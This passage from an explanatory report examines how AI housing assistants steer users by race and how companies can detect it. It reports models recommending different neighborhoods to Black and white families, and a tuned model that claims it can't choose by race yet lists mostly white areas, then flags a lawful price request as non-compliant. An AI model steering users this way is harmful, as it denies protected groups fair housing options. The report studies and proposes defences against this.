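The small model beat GPT-4o on safety, but GPT-4o was the judge and had also written the replies that the small model learned to imitate, so it may have favored their format. The researchers checked GPT-4o's safety verdicts against those of four people, two of them legal experts. GPT-4o and the person agreed 95.56 percent of the time when both picked a winner, but only 64 percent of the time when ties were included. The lower figure matters more here because nearly half the safety comparisons with GPT-4o were ties.

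Adding more safety examples during fine-tuning could also make the model less helpful, and the version the researchers chose used only a quarter of the examples.

In one of the study's own examples, GPT-4o judged the tuned model's reply safer even though it gave the user more or less the list they had asked for. The user wanted a "mostly white neighborhood in Seattle". The untuned Llama model named five and gave a percentage of white residents for each. The tuned model said it couldn't choose by race, then suggested Capitol Hill, Queen Anne, Ballard and Greenwood. The first three were on the untuned model's list, at over 80 percent white. Greenwood was one of the two areas that a model had named for white families in the FairHome paper.

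The user then asked for homes under $500,000 "for them", probably meaning in those neighborhoods. The tuned model labeled this request non-compliant too, although a price limit is lawful.

### Fixed-rule retrieval and human handover

If ordinary code searches the listings by price, size and commute, as Lo recommends, the user's race can affect which homes it finds only if it has already affected the search request. This doesn't catch unfair rules, such as Redfin's minimum prices, or check what the model later writes about the homes. The search also can't use preferences that the database has no field for, such as a street with little traffic. It doesn't have to lead to more refusals, though. None of the models in Lo's test refused a request, even from renters who mentioned a voucher.

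Handing the conversation to a person makes sense when someone needs an exception to a rule or disputes an answer. It is a poor remedy for steering in general, since HUD's paired tests found that human agents steer too. It is also slow. Staff who spent two minutes on each of the 18,300 alarms in the example with a 1 percent false-alarm rate would need 610 hours, mostly for harmless messages. Users who mention a disability or their religion might wait longer than everyone else.

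Agents who use chatbots can also act as a human check on them. Michael Akinwumi of the National Fair Housing Alliance reminded agents that their license "does not transfer to the AI vendor", according to Larsen. He advised them to find out how the model interprets phrases such as "safe area". A model's own explanation can be misleading, so a more reliable test would be to resend the request without the client's race or family details and see whether the recommended areas change.

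### Monitoring after release

Zillow's engineers recommend collecting user feedback and regularly having people review a sample of messages. The mistakes they find can go into the phrase list or the classifier's training data. This works well for false alarms, because the system records every alarm.

Missed violations are much harder to find. In the same example, the classifier does not flag 981,700 messages, and 1,600 of them are violations. A reviewer who reads 1,000 of these messages at random can expect to find only one or two. It is more efficient to review messages that the classifier almost flagged, along with a sample of unflagged messages that contain an identity cue.

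User complaints are a limited safeguard because a user who receives a polite list of five areas doesn't know what other users received. A company should also compare how often the assistant refuses requests from different groups of users.

Monitoring costs users some privacy, even if the company removes names and addresses before anyone reads their conversations.

### What companies reported using in 2026

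Zillow has published more about its safeguards than its competitors have about theirs. In March 2026 it launched AI mode, an assistant on its own site and app. Zillow (2026) says the classifier checks customers' questions and the assistant's replies. Inman's *Zillow goes AI mode with new home search assistant* (2026) reported that the tool was in beta and would reach users in stages during the year.

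For its app inside ChatGPT, Zillow gives ChatGPT fair housing guidance with each request and runs the classifier on what ChatGPT sends back and on its neighborhood descriptions. Staff also test the app with queries that range from "white neighborhoods" to searches for accessible homes, and they have reviewed hundreds of multi-turn instructions meant to provoke a violation. Zillow acknowledges that "there's always a chance something could slip through".

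Stevens told Congress that Zillow reviews the risks of its AI systems before launch and audits them periodically (*Written Testimony of Nicholas Stevens*, 2025). He added that 15 other organizations, including real estate platforms and universities, were using the classifier. Zillow (2024) told a Colorado task force that it continuously tests its models and training data.

Zillow does not appear to have published the results of these tests or a newer accuracy figure for the classifier. It mentions fairness evaluations but does not say whether they compare replies to matched users.

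Online Marketplaces' *Zillow Puts Its AI Promises to the Test With New Conversational Tool* lists rival products from Homes.com, Redfin and Zumper. These companies may well have safeguards, but none appears to have published a comparable account of them.

### Two harmless replies that add up to steering

Phrase lists and classifiers share a limitation that better training can't fix. They check one message or reply at a time, while steering often lies in the difference between two replies. Here is an invented pair:

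| Request | Reply |
| --- | --- |
| "We need four bedrooms in Chicago, on a quiet street with good schools for our two kids." | "Try Edison Park, North Center or Lincoln Square. All three have quiet streets and well-regarded schools." |
| The same request, plus "We're a Black family." | "Try Chatham, Auburn Gresham or South Shore. All three have quiet streets and a strong sense of community." |

Both replies are polite and mention no protected characteristic, so even a perfect classifier should let them through. But the first family gets three areas on the North Side, and the second gets three majority-Black areas on the South Side. The second reply also leaves out schools, although the family asked about them. Samad and colleagues found this pattern in Chicago with GPT-4o and Claude.

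Using a classifier to check users' requests doesn't help prevent steering, because a family that mentions its own race has done nothing wrong. If the classifier flagged those requests, Black families who mentioned their race would get worse service than families who didn't.

### Checking replies with the identity swapped

To find this kind of steering, a company has to know what the assistant would have told someone else. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI study, replayed the opening messages of real ChatGPT conversations as if the user had a different name, and used a second model to compare the replies. It replayed only the opening messages because a different first reply might have changed what the user wrote next.

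Overall, the second model rated fewer than 0.1 percent of pairs as showing harmful gender stereotypes. Its ratings for racial stereotypes were generally even lower, except in restaurant recommendations, where ChatGPT might suggest an Asian restaurant to someone with an Asian-sounding name, which is uncomfortably similar to suggesting a neighborhood. The second model's ratings matched people's less closely for race than for gender, so the low figures for race may be less reliable.

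A housing company could run a similar check every week:

1. Sample opening messages that contain an identity cue and remove personal details.
2. Write matched versions of each message, one without the cue and at least one with a different cue. Leave the budget, commute and other needs unchanged.
3. Run each version several times on the same frozen set of listings, always in a new conversation.
4. Use code to compare the areas, rents, schools and number of homes. Have a model compare the wording without knowing which version produced which reply.
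5. Compare the differences between versions with the differences between repeated runs of the same version.

The last step separates the effect of the cue from chance. Suppose every reply names five areas. Two runs of the same version share 3.6 areas on average, so 1.4 differ by chance. Two runs of different versions share 2.1 on average, so 2.9 differ. The cue therefore accounts for a difference of about 1.5 areas.

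*Position* (2026) recommends fixing the random choices a model makes as it writes, so that they aren't mistaken for differences between groups. That helps where the developer allows it, but the company should still try several wordings. In one of OpenAI's examples, the mix of replies depended on the user's name when the request was for "5" projects, but not when it was for "some".

*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) contains useful grading instructions for comparing the wording of replies. The grader receives two replies from the model, one given with the user's identity markers present and one with them removed. It rates only how much the replies differ in substance and doesn't guess why. The researchers work out the cause from many such pairs. A housing company should also rate tone, because a discouraging answer can be steering even if it lists the same homes.

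Running the check on a thousand messages, with two versions of each and five runs per version, would produce 10,000 replies and cost about $57 at the rate Lo paid for a bare model. A full product with a search system would cost more. Five runs per version would be too slow before each live reply, so the company could instead let a copy of the model that hasn't received the cue choose the areas, and use the weekly check to see whether steering persists.

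Any steering test needs more than one kind of cue. Tonneau and colleagues compared cues to race across nine combinations of model and task. Dialect pointed in a different direction from the majority of cues in six combinations and earlier conversations did so in five, but names rarely did.

Even a thorough check that changes the user's race and compares the replies will miss harm caused by treating every user the same way. It would not have detected Redfin's minimum prices. It would also detect nothing if the assistant gave all users the list it now gives white users, because the replies would match.

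### Needs the assistant still has to hear

Ignoring identity works well for race, which by itself gives no reason to recommend different homes, but it fails for disability. If the software deletes "I use a wheelchair" from a user's request, it may recommend apartments that she can't enter. Christian and Mazor acknowledge that fairness sometimes depends on knowing such facts.

A company can handle this by turning what users write about themselves into housing needs before the search begins:

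| What the user writes | What the search should receive | What it should not assume |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "I use a wheelchair" | A step-free route to the home, on any floor | That she wants the ground floor |
| "I have a guide dog" | No filter on pet policy | That she can live only in pet-friendly buildings |
| "I have a voucher" | The rent the program allows, and any legal refusals of vouchers | That she belongs in a cheaper area |
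| "I'm a Black mother of two" | The number of bedrooms, once she confirms it | Anything based on her race or sex |
| "We keep kosher" | The distance to a kosher grocery, if they want one nearby | That they want Jewish neighbors |

With the user's permission, the company could store these needs instead of a general profile. She wouldn't have to explain her disability again, and the search system would never receive her race.

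The translating model still receives the whole message, so it could steer at this step. It might turn "a quiet area" into different ZIP codes for a Black user and a white one. But the swapped-identity check works particularly well here, because code can compare two search requests field by field without a model to rate their tone.

The larger risk is that the system has no field for something a user needs. A user with a lung condition may need a smoke-free building, and a user on dialysis may need to live near a clinic. Before searching, the assistant should show the user the requirements it will use and ask whether any are missing, which requires one extra message from the user.
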